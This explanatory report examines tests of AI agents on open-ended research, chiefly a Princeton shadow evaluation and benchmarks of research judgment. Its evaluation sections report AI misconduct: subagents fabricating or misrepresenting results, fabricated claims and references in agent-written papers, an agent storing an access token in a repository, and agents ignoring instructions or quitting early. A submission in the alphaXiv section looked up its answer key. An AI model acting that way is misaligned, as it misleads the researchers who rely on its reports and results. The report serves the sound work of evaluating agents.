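# How quickly training and scaffolds could overcome AI agents' limits in open-ended research

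## What open-ended research demands of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a terminal, a web browser and graphics processors (GPUs) to work towards a goal over many steps. AI companies use agents for a growing share of their own research, mainly to write code, run experiments and find faults in training runs. As of December 2026, agents can do most of the engineering in AI research, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October, OpenAI's agents working without human help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but still struggled with research judgment and with planning experiments.

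That weakness concerns open-ended research, in which the researcher has to choose the hypotheses, the evidence that would settle them and the standard of success. In the summer of 2026, a team led from Princeton University published a test of AI agents on such research, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' own authors rejected the agents' work. In an accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan asked how quickly more targeted training and better scaffolds (the software around the model) could overcome the agents' lack of creativity and judgment. Some members of the team have publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement of AI is near. They disclose this as a possible bias, and they brought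 in collaborators who do not all share the view.

The answer matters because many forecasts of very fast AI progress rest on AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. How much this speeds up progress depends on the slowest part of the work. Under Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If half of AI research becomes a hundred times faster, the whole only about doubles in speed; if nine tenths does, the whole speeds up about ninefold. Open-ended work will therefore limit the overall speedup if it stays at a human pace. If training and scaffolds soon enable agents to do it faster, other limits will take its place, such as the supply of computing power, and Kapoor and Narayanan leave open how severe those will be. The formula is only a rough guide, since a laboratory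 with very fast engineering could make up for mediocre research choices by running more experiments, as far as its computing power allows.

### The model and the scaffold

The model is the trained part of an agent, a large network of numerical weights that takes in text and produces text. It cannot run commands or keep notes by itself. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, supplies these abilities. Its core is a loop in which the scaffold puts the goal, the standing instructions and the record so far into the model's input, and the model writes its next step, such as a request to run a script. The scaffold runs the script, adds the output to the record and calls the model again. On a project of several days, the record becomes too long for the model's input, so the scaffold also has to compress old material and store notes for later. It may also start subagents, which are further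 copies of the model, each with a separate record and a narrower job, such as reviewing a draft.

*SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, defines the scaffold as every part of the agent that is fixed code or fixed text, and treats everything else as model output. One model can run in several scaffolds, so a failure may come from either the model or the scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried two combinations. They ran two projects with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that accepts models from different companies, then repeated one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models. Because the model and scaffold changed together, the comparison can show that a failure occurs in both set-ups, but not whether the model or the scaffold caused a difference between them.

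### One research project, step by step

One of the two questions in that test came from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and three coauthors. It concerns models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables. A user supplies rows with known answers, such as patients with a diagnosis, and rows without them, and the model fills in the missing answers in a single pass, with no training on that table. Its accuracy can drop without warning when the new rows come from a different population, and the true answers often arrive late or never. The task is to build a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy on a new batch has dropped materially. The detector must also use something particular to this class of model, so that the same idea would fail or do worse on a conventional classifier.

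Someone first had to decide that this question was worth months of work. No program can score that choice when a researcher makes it, though citations or working products may show years later that the choice was good. Here, the human authors chose the question and gave it to the agents.

The next step is to form a hypothesis. Models of this kind use their example rows at prediction time and run fast enough to answer hundreds of queries about one batch. A researcher might therefore guess that withholding a few example rows makes predictions unstable, especially where accuracy has fallen. An expert can have an opinion on this guess before anyone tests it, but an automatic check can't assess it until there are test results.

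To test the detector, the researcher has to choose the tables, decide whether to distort them artificially or look for data in which the population really changed, pick rival detectors for comparison, and decide how large an advantage over them would matter. A script can confirm that the files load and that no test rows have leaked into the reference batch, but it can't determine whether the distortions resemble changes a hospital would see.

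Execution is the part best suited to automatic checks. The code runs or crashes, and the GPU job finishes or hangs. At the end, the detector gets a score for how well its alarms separate harmful changes from harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Interpreting the result takes more than that number. Suppose the detector scores 0.55. The idea may be wrong, the datasets may be too small to reveal the effect, or the code may contain a mistake that no test covers. Each diagnosis calls for a different next step, but the score alone is not enough to tell which is correct. The researcher then has to decide whether to repair the experiment, try another signal or abandon the approach and start over, and the consequences of a bad decision appear days later.

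Last, someone must judge when the work is good enough. A script can check the page count, but reviewers have to judge the worth of the contribution, and their judgments are inconsistent. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, sent a set of papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

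A task is verifiable if an automatic check, such as a test suite, a training loss or a proof checker, can score its success. The detector project would become verifiable if somebody fixed the tables, the distortions and the rival methods and asked for the highest score. An agent could then hill-climb all night, trying variants and keeping those that raise the score. But whoever set up the task this way would already have done much of the open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that hill climbing does not produce the candidate hypotheses, the decision about what evidence would settle the question, or the recognition that an approach has failed.

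Most measurements of AI's research ability test work whose results can be verified. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and largely leave out generating and ranking ideas. Actual use is similarly skewed. For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, design, building, running, analysis and communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share, and people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. The small share is weak evidence about agents' ability, since a plan takes far fewer words than a codebase and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

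### Judgment and creative problem solving

Research judgment, which much of the literature calls research taste, is skill at choosing questions, experiments and directions before the results are known. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure it in language models, divides it into strategic taste, which is skill at choosing what to work on, and tactical taste, which is skill at choosing how to go about it. The decision to work on the silent failures of table-reading models was strategic, while the decision whether to try the first detector on ten real datasets or on one artificial dataset is tactical. Both kinds of taste save computing power, because a researcher who picks informative experiments needs fewer of them.

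Agents appear to be better at the strategic kind, at least in broad outline. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that compares agents' proposals with the research that human communities later published, found that agents propose many of a community's directions but seldom its concrete approaches. Agreement with later publications is an imperfect measure, since an agent could be right where a whole field is wrong. In this benchmark, though, the proposals that departed from human research tended to be weaker.

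Tactical choices are also hard to judge when they are made. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Tasteful Agent* that a wrong decision often looks reasonable at the time, and that the harm becomes clear only after the agent has used a large part of its budget. They define good taste by the agent's choices at decision forks, where two directions are open and later work shows which was better. An agent with good taste picks the direction with the higher expected value on a measure of the final outcome, using only the project's record up to that point.

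Creative problem solving means finding a new approach or framing after the first ones have failed. It differs from listing ideas at the start, which agents do well. In the Princeton test, the original researchers on both papers found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and close to their own. In the detector question, for example, older methods compare two batches of data and raise an alarm whenever they differ, so they also fire on harmless changes, such as a rescaled column. One response is to adjust the threshold. The creative response was to check whether the change had hurt accuracy.

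A much larger experiment offers some evidence on originality. People set broad themes, and 936 agents chose their own hypotheses and designs. In a blind comparison, the agents' studies scored higher than recent human preprints for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*. About 20% of the agents' studies introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, against 89% of the human papers. Because the comparison looked at finished papers, it cannot show whether the agents lacked new ideas at the outset or failed to find them when a project ran into trouble.

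### Three ways to improve an agent

The most direct remedy is to train an already trained model further on examples from one domain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general model trained further on a large set of radiological images. For research judgment, the examples would be decisions together with their outcomes. Published papers contain few of these because they mostly report the experiments that worked.

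A common way to produce such data is distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions cases in which about 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough. The teacher is usually a stronger model, in which case distillation alone cannot improve the best models. But the teacher can instead be a model with more information. Pan and colleagues used the same model as both teacher and student, and told the teacher which direction had turned out better.

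Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no worked examples. The model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from people who rate the outputs or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. This is harder in the detector project, where only the execution step provides a score that is both easy to get and trustworthy. A judge model, a language model that scores ideas or papers, could provide the reward for the other steps if its scores distinguish strong research from weak.

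*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, defines scaffold changes as changes to prompts, memory or tools that leave the model's parameters fixed. For example, a developer might add a file that reminds the agent of its deadline, or a rule that makes it start over after several bad reviews. Such changes need no training run, and both outsiders and the company that owns the model can make them. But they can only draw on what the model is already able to do, and the Princeton study's coauthors disagree about what that is. Some attribute the agents' failures to a lack of creativity, others to "epistemic lock-in", an inability to let go of a first conclusion. A forced restart might bring out better ideas if the problem is lock-in, but if the model has none to offer, the restart will produce the same result and the improvement has to come from training.

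## Where agents failed when given real research questions

Several developers have tested whether their agents can do open-ended research by submitting the agents' papers to conferences where the reviewers do not know who wrote them. In 2025, a paper by The AI Scientist, a system designed to take a project from first idea to finished manuscript, passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading AI conference, according to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026). Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that reviewers accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute. People had contributed to Carl's papers to varying degrees.

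These acceptances are weaker evidence than they seem. The developers of The AI Scientist submitted three papers to a venue that accepts 70% of submissions, and one passed. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, the information scientist Jodi Schneider remarks that a mediocre graduate student could manage that. Developers can also generate papers cheaply, submit many of them and report only the successes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study that counted the failures too. Only 10 of its 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed an automated review, and human reviewers still found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work.

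Blind reviewers can also miss problems because they usually judge the manuscript without running the code. Many are not experts on the question, since conferences match papers to reviewers by software, and NeurIPS does not expect them to verify every line. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) measured how scores changed when reviewers also saw the code and logs behind agents' papers. The average score fell for all three agents, by 0.42 to 0.86 points. Some form of fabrication, such as results that did not match the logs or references to nonexistent papers, appeared in 26% of the papers by Claude Code, 41% by Codex and 82% by Kimi Code.

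Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the question well and would take the time to check the answer. In their method, called shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as if they were reviewing for a conference. The agent cannot find the answer online or remember it from training. The authors have spent months on the same question, so they can tell whether the agent made progress. The method also resembles how many forecasts assume AI companies would use agents, with researchers handing them whole projects and judging the results.

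### The set-up

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was the detector for table-reading models, which the team calls the TabPFN project. The other, from a paper by David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute and their coauthors, was about the "personas" of language models. These are stable patterns of behaviour, such as formality or caution. Further training on suitable text can strengthen one of these traits, and researchers can treat the resulting change in the model's weights as a direction in a mathematical space. The agent had to find out whether a persona breaks down into such directions, which researchers could then measure, combine and use to control the model. It also had to test whether these directions affect behaviour that the training had not targeted.

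Each project went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. The agent had $3,000 of credit for model calls, further credit for GPUs, a Linux machine, the open web and five days, which the team later extended to six. The original papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets they considered sufficient. The agent could check its remaining money and time at any moment, start subagents and keep a research log. For feedback, it had three outside AI reviewing tools and a reviewing subagent that received only the finished PDF and NeurIPS's review form.

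The team intervened three times, each time helping the agents. It fixed a bug in OpenClaw, added the sixth day so that the agents could run experiments they had listed as next steps, and asked for a more readable rewrite of both papers. Two earlier dry runs, with the model's reasoning switched off, had produced papers so poor that the team never sent them to the authors.

### Two rejections

The authors rejected both papers. In the overall score, 1 is a strong reject and 6 a strong accept.

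| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The TabPFN agent did not deliver the detector the question called for. It tried several signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could reveal a change in how the columns relate to the answer when the columns themselves look the same. Viet Nguyen, who wrote the review, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the agent generalised from a few failed signals to all possible ones. The agent was probably right about the signals it tested, since Nguyen had also found that they fail. The paper also proposed a detector that works with any classifier, but Nguyen recognised it as an existing method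 or part of one. It scored 0.76 on artificially distorted data and 0.60 on real changes, which is not far above guessing.

The Personas agent picked five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), trained models on text typical of each, and measured the effect mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. Africa, who reviewed the agent's paper, objected that this measure may be circular, since a model trained on formal text will use formal words whether or not anything deeper has changed. The agent conceded in its main result that changing the weights had no advantage over activation steering, an older technique that alters a model's internal signals while it runs. Africa was interested in one smaller finding. Earlier research had shown that narrow training on harmful answers can make a model misbehave broadly, and the agent found that training only on the style of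 such answers did not.

The agents handled the engineering much better. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, got outside reviews by email and typeset complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. The bug in OpenClaw was the only technical obstacle that required human help.

The agents also reported their results honestly. The Personas agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and dropped the paper's main claim when the comparison overturned it. Subagents made up or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case before the final draft. The worst lapse that Kirgis and colleagues found was that one agent had saved an access token in the project's repository.

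### From good ideas to weak papers

The agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable, but the papers went wrong when the first results were disappointing. The team read the logs for more than a hundred hours and identified five failures.

The agents had poor judgment about how much evidence a good paper needs. The Personas agent planned to compare three methods and set aside 42 hours for exploration. After five hours it had some basic positive results from the first method, and it dropped the other two. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. Both agents ran their tests on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked. A promising idea can easily fail such a test because a modest effect does not show up in so little data. The agents also began with their most ambitious hypothesis and worked downwards,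 so hasty rejection steered them towards their weakest one.

The team had seen this haste in the dry runs and tried to prevent it by barring the agents from writing the paper in the first 48 hours, unless a subagent rated the exploration as sufficient. But a similar weakness could make the subagent lift the ban too early, because it had to judge how much exploration was enough.

The agents also lacked creative problem solving. The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision across the two projects, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. For the TabPFN paper, it pointed out that a null result over six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage", which is also Nguyen's main criticism. For the Personas paper, it asked how a fixed word list could distinguish verbosity from topic. A researcher with those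 comments might have designed a stronger test or approached the question differently. The agents instead added caveats and narrowed their claims. In a progress report, Africa observed that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

Part of the problem was that the agents could not tell which criticisms mattered most. The reviews mixed fatal objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They also gave too much weight to praise. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts while the other tools were far more critical, and both agents cited the favourable verdict in their final reports. Even the reviewing subagent was too lenient, mostly returning a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. Two bad papers are not enough to show whether AI reviewers of this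 quality could provide the reward in RL, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well on them.

A researcher without a new idea can still abandon a bad approach and start again. The agents did this only on a small scale. When a repeat of the TabPFN experiments on a second model seemed to reverse the findings, the agent checked the statistics and found its own error. But it never reconsidered the whole project. It committed to writing a paper about a negative result, then went through ten rounds of review and revision that all ended in a weak reject. OpenClaw let it start a subagent with no knowledge of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used subagents this way, although they routinely used them for other jobs. The Personas agent did try one new method late, in a nine-hour test on three GPUs during the extra day, but it stopped there after the test failed.

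The agents also managed their resources badly. The Personas agent used just over a third of its credit for model calls and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although their instructions encouraged them to spend the rest. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people. An agent can edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, while a person would need more than seven hours to rescue one.

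Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. They acknowledged the rules on exploration early in the project and later ignored them. Only one of the two used its paid credit for refine.ink, the best reviewing tool it had. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for exceeding its nine-page limit. The agents probably lost track because old material is compressed on long projects, which can remove instructions. The bug in OpenClaw may have made this worse. It occurred 14 times in the TabPFN project and five times in the Personas project, and each time the agent lost its accumulated record and restarted from its files and a short summary. The team doubts that the resets changed the outcome, since both projects failed in the same ways.

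### What the coauthors expected, and how they explain the failures

Before the experiments, twelve of the collaborators filled in a survey. They knew the details of the scaffold but not the research questions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the authors would give an agent's paper at least a weak accept, though answers ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Their median estimate for a more modest success, such as a defensible answer in an unpublishable paper, was 60%. The agents' minor findings fall short of that, because neither paper properly answered its question.

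The collaborators predicted the agents' research failures better than their engineering performance. Seven of the twelve named creativity and judgment as the likely cause of failure, and ten expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. However, nine of the eleven who answered a question about particular events expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, but none did. Seven expected selective reporting of results and four expected lies about an experiment, but the team found neither in the final papers. These wrong predictions make it harder to dismiss the study's findings as a product of the collaborators' expectations, at least where the agents did well.

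They were less sure about the remedy. When asked whether a stronger scaffold could have fixed a failure to reach even the modest standard, three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. A later rerun of the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex reproduced most of the failures, so OpenClaw alone is unlikely to be the cause.

The coauthors' explanations for the agents' poor response to failure include a lack of creativity, epistemic lock-in, plain errors of reasoning, and functional fixedness, which is the inability to see a familiar thing in a new role. The logs fit several of these. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches in fourteen hours, but it spent the rest of the project defending its first conclusion, that no detector of this kind could work. That looks like lock-in, but the conclusion also rested on a logical error, which the agent's own reviewer caught. A lack of creativity best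 explains why the hypotheses became less interesting over time. Kirgis and colleagues chose the term "creative problem solving" because it describes what the task required and leaves open why the agents fell short.

### How far two rejections can be trusted

The study covers only two questions, both about empirical machine learning, and five runs, including the dry runs and the rerun. Other AI research may need less creativity, and nobody knows how much of the progress at AI companies depends on such open-ended work. The study also didn't test human researchers under the same conditions. The original authors took months and used far more GPU time, so the scores do not show how a good researcher would have done in six days. However, neither agent came close to using up its budget, and the graders complained mainly about which experiments the agents chose, not how many they ran.

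The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way. This affected at least one reaction. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment that Africa would have left out of a formal review. One member of the core team, Stephan Rabanser, is also a coauthor of the original TabPFN paper. But most of the criticisms do not depend on which method a grader prefers. For example, a word list that partly measures its own training data is a problem under any approach. The agents' own reviewers had also reached similar verdicts without knowing the original papers.

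The core team has publicly doubted runaway self-improvement, and this could have affected which questions it chose and how it read the logs. It published the expert reviews and survey responses, along with the agent's logs for the paper that is now public, so that others can check its work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they would like the core team for future tests to include "adversarial collaborators", researchers who expect a different result.

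Two features of the design probably made the agents look worse. First, the agents had to submit a paper, so an agent whose ideas had all failed had little choice but to write up the failure, whereas a human researcher might have submitted nothing. This requirement explains why an agent would submit a negative paper, but not why it would settle on one with most of its time and money left. Second, the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The study therefore gives a lower bound on what the best models of mid-2026 could do. The team plans further tests with Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a larger set of papers.

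### The society of agents on alphaXiv

The experiment with 936 agents partly supports this. From 19 August to 12 November 2026, human-run laboratories let agents do research together on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv led the study. Maier (2026) writes in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that the project grew from one laboratory to 35 and ended with 936 agents and 936 studies. Each agent typically led one study, according to Times Higher Education.

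About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People supplied the hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The laboratories reported their own compliance with this rule, and the organisers could not fully verify it, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*.

The favourable comparison with human research comes from AI judges. Two Gemini models rated 202 agent papers and 202 matching human preprints on a 10-point scale, without knowing who wrote them. According to the Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, the agent papers averaged 9.02 for experimental rigour and the human preprints 7.00. The human preprints averaged higher for novelty (7.45 to 7.05) and significance (7.34 to 7.04).

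There are good reasons to discount these ratings. Maier reports that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The rigour may therefore owe more to one laboratory's procedure than to agents in general. The judges also read only the text, and in the same project, all 21 set-ups of text-only AI judges failed a simple check that used text with its words scrambled. Given this evidence, a gap of 0.4 points in novelty is too small to mean much.

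The much wider gap in new concepts, 20% of agent studies against about 90% of human papers, comes from a separate comparison limited to continual learning. This field studies how to teach a model new things without erasing what it knew before. It was the agents' largest research topic, and the organisers compared the 125 core agent studies on it with 166 papers accepted at major conferences in 2025 and 2026. They found that 76% of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing method, against 11% of the agent studies. Most agents diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built themselves and proposed no solution. The comparison favours the human papers, because conferences select for new methods and nobody had selected the agent studies. Selection could explain a good part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

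The logs and papers contain the same mistake Nguyen found in the TabPFN paper. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Times Higher Education reports that agents without human direction clustered around small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. Limited hardware and budgets may have contributed, because most experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

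The agents were much better at finding errors when they could run the code. One laboratory founded a journal with agents as editors and referees. The agent editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious gap between the code and the claims in each. In one, a script looked up the answer key. Soon after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%. Referees who saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation.

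Discussion among the agents did little to make their work more original. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early high-scoring approach and explored less. Adding more agents of the same kind is therefore unlikely to make up for what a single agent lacks, at least when they share results this way.

### What an improvement would have to fix

A better model or scaffold would have to enable agents to do the following:

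- Design a first test large and realistic enough that a negative result is a good reason to drop the hypothesis.
- Distinguish "these attempts failed" from "this cannot work", and a technical fault from a finding.
- Pick out the one criticism in a review that would sink the paper, and respond with a new experiment instead of a caveat.
- Find a new approach or framing once the opening ideas have failed.
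- Abandon a whole direction while enough time and money remain to try another.
- Plan around an agent's own working speed, and keep going while more work could still improve the result.
- Retain instructions over a project of several days.
- Turn the diagnosis of a problem into a method or concept that other researchers can use.

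## Measuring research judgment separately from execution

When a project fails, the outcome alone does not show whether the agent chose a bad direction or carried out a good one badly. Success is also ambiguous, because careful engineering can rescue a mediocre plan. The Princeton team read the logs to tell these causes apart, but nobody can do that for every new model. Benchmarks of research judgment therefore try to hold execution constant or remove it, so that the score depends mainly on the choice of direction.

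### Choosing at a recorded fork

Pan and colleagues built their benchmark, Taste-Bench, from work that agents had already done. Developers often run an agent several times on the same task, and two attempts may proceed alike up to some point and then diverge. If one succeeds and the other fails, the decision fork between them can be used as a test question with a known answer. The model under test sees the task, the record up to the fork and a neutral description of the two directions, but nothing that happened later. The correct choice is the direction that led to the better outcome.

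One question comes from a task to repair a damaged language model. Corruption in the table that turns pieces of text into numbers had raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent had noticed that the numbers in the table were too small. It could search for the best factor for rescaling the whole table, or it could train the table on text while leaving the rest of the model alone. Training lowered the loss to 7.38, while the best rescaling lowered it only to 10.15, even though rescaling follows naturally from what the agent had noticed.

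Parallel attempts expose mistakes that the agent never noticed. To find mistakes that an agent did notice, Pan and colleagues searched single runs for detours, in which the agent committed to a direction, hit a failure and then completed the task another way. They placed the fork just before the first commitment, so the model under test has to recognise the mistake earlier than the original agent did. GPT-5.6 Sol found the detours. It had to reject any case in which nobody could have named the better direction before seeing the failure. It also had to quote each step from the record, and a script checked the quotes.

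A fork is a fair test only if the decision caused the difference in outcome. Two attempts differ in many ways after they diverge, and the agent that chose the better direction may also have carried it out better. Pan and colleagues therefore filtered the forks in three steps. They first used GPT-5.6 Sol to reject pairs in which a crash, a missing dependency or luck explained the gap. They then had four other models try to answer each question from the wording of the two options alone, and dropped the question if all four succeeded. Finally, they gave the same four models the full record, including the outcome, and kept the question only if all four agreed with the label. Of 4,657 candidate forks, 502 remained, 390 from software engineering and 112 from AI research.

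Two human reviewers checked a sample. Of the 172 judgments in which they considered one decision clearly better, 170 matched the label. The reviewers had already seen the outcomes, so the check supports the labels but does not show how well people would choose in advance.

Many models favour an option because of its position. Each question therefore appears twice, with the options reversed the second time, and a model gets credit only if it is right both times. Random guessing scores 25%. The table gives the results for seven of the 14 models, in percent. The second-to-last column covers questions that a fact in the record had already settled, and the last covers questions that only further work could settle.

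| Model | Average | Research | Engineering | Fact already visible | More work needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7 | 62.5 | 56.9 | 79.7 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 55.6 | 75.9 | 23.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5 | 64.3 | 46.7 | 67.1 | 24.6 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54.6 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 67.1 | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53.9 | 59.8 | 47.9 | 69.0 | 26.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.0 | 54.5 | 43.6 | 67.7 | 14.5 |
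| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 37.7 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 54.4 | 18.8 |
| Mean of all 14 | 46.9 | 50.8 | 43.0 | 62.3 | 21.0 |

The best score, 59.7%, is about 10 points above the 50% that a model with firm but arbitrary preferences would get. The 25% baseline is lower because it assumes a fresh guess for each order. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer in both orders on 448 of the 502 questions, and about 65% of those answers were right, so its judgment at these forks is modestly better than chance.

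Accuracy depends heavily on how much an observer would need to see before the better direction became clear. Pan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort the questions on this basis. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy was 62.3% where a decisive fact was already in the record and 42.9% where the model had to combine several hints. It fell to 31.5% where the next observation would settle the matter, and to 21.0% where only a completed check or more substantial work would. About 29% of the research questions fall into this hardest group, compared with 9% of the engineering questions.

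How the team selected the forks probably explains why some scores are below chance. A detour enters the benchmark only because an agent first took the wrong direction, and a model with similar biases will tend to repeat the mistake. Removing easily guessed questions also raises the share in which the first impression is misleading. The low scores are therefore good evidence that models have trouble foreseeing certain failures, but they do not show how often an agent's ordinary decisions are wrong.

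More reasoning barely changed the results. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 0.2 points and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rose by 2.2, both within the margin of error. Luna did improve on the research questions, from 43.8% to 54.5%, but there are only 112 of them. Both models reasoned longest about the forks where they did worst. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the deciding evidence is not available yet. If that is right, an agent at such a fork should run a small experiment before committing, something the agents in the Princeton test did badly.

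### Agreement with experienced researchers

Taste-Bench needs a recorded outcome, which many AI safety questions lack. For example, no experiment today can settle how a future system will behave. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic's fellowship programme, uses the preferences of experienced researchers instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 safety research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

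The researchers' first scores were almost useless as a standard, because when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another agreed only 53% of the time. Using transcripts of the discussions, Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty, and in 17% one researcher had misread the proposal. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence.

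For the benchmark, the team kept only such confident judgments, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. To estimate human accuracy, the team compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and found 77% agreement. Agreement was 83% in a stricter comparison that used only pairs a single other researcher had scored in full, but it covered only 50 pairs.

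The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The others did no better than chance within the margin of error, and the weakest scored about 41%. Because there were so few pairs, each score is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so even Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague while the models answered alone.

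Part of the models' trouble has little to do with research. The researchers and the models both had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but when both proposals answered the same question, the models based 42% of their written justifications on that question. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy. Unlike on Taste-Bench, more reasoning also helped Fable 5, raising its accuracy from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. A written proposal contains most of what an expert would use to judge it, so models can gain more from studying it closely.

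### Citations and carried-out ideas

*TastyBench* compares models' choices with how quickly papers gathered citations, rather than with experts' opinions about what will turn out well. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for reasoning by the average number of citations they gained per month in their first 15 months. A model reads summaries of two papers' core ideas, without the results, and chooses which project is more promising. The benchmark combines many of these choices into the model's ranking of all 38 papers.

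The leading models of late 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, produced rankings that were almost unrelated to the citations. No human researcher took the test, so it is hard to say how bad this is. Citations also depend on the authors' fame and the computing power they could afford. Since researchers mostly publish what worked, the test cannot show whether a model would recognise an idea that will fail.

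*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) extends the approach to six disciplines, from physics to finance, and replaces citation speed with a seven-component index. Models generally did better with tools for looking up bibliometric data, so the test may measure recognition of established work more than foresight.

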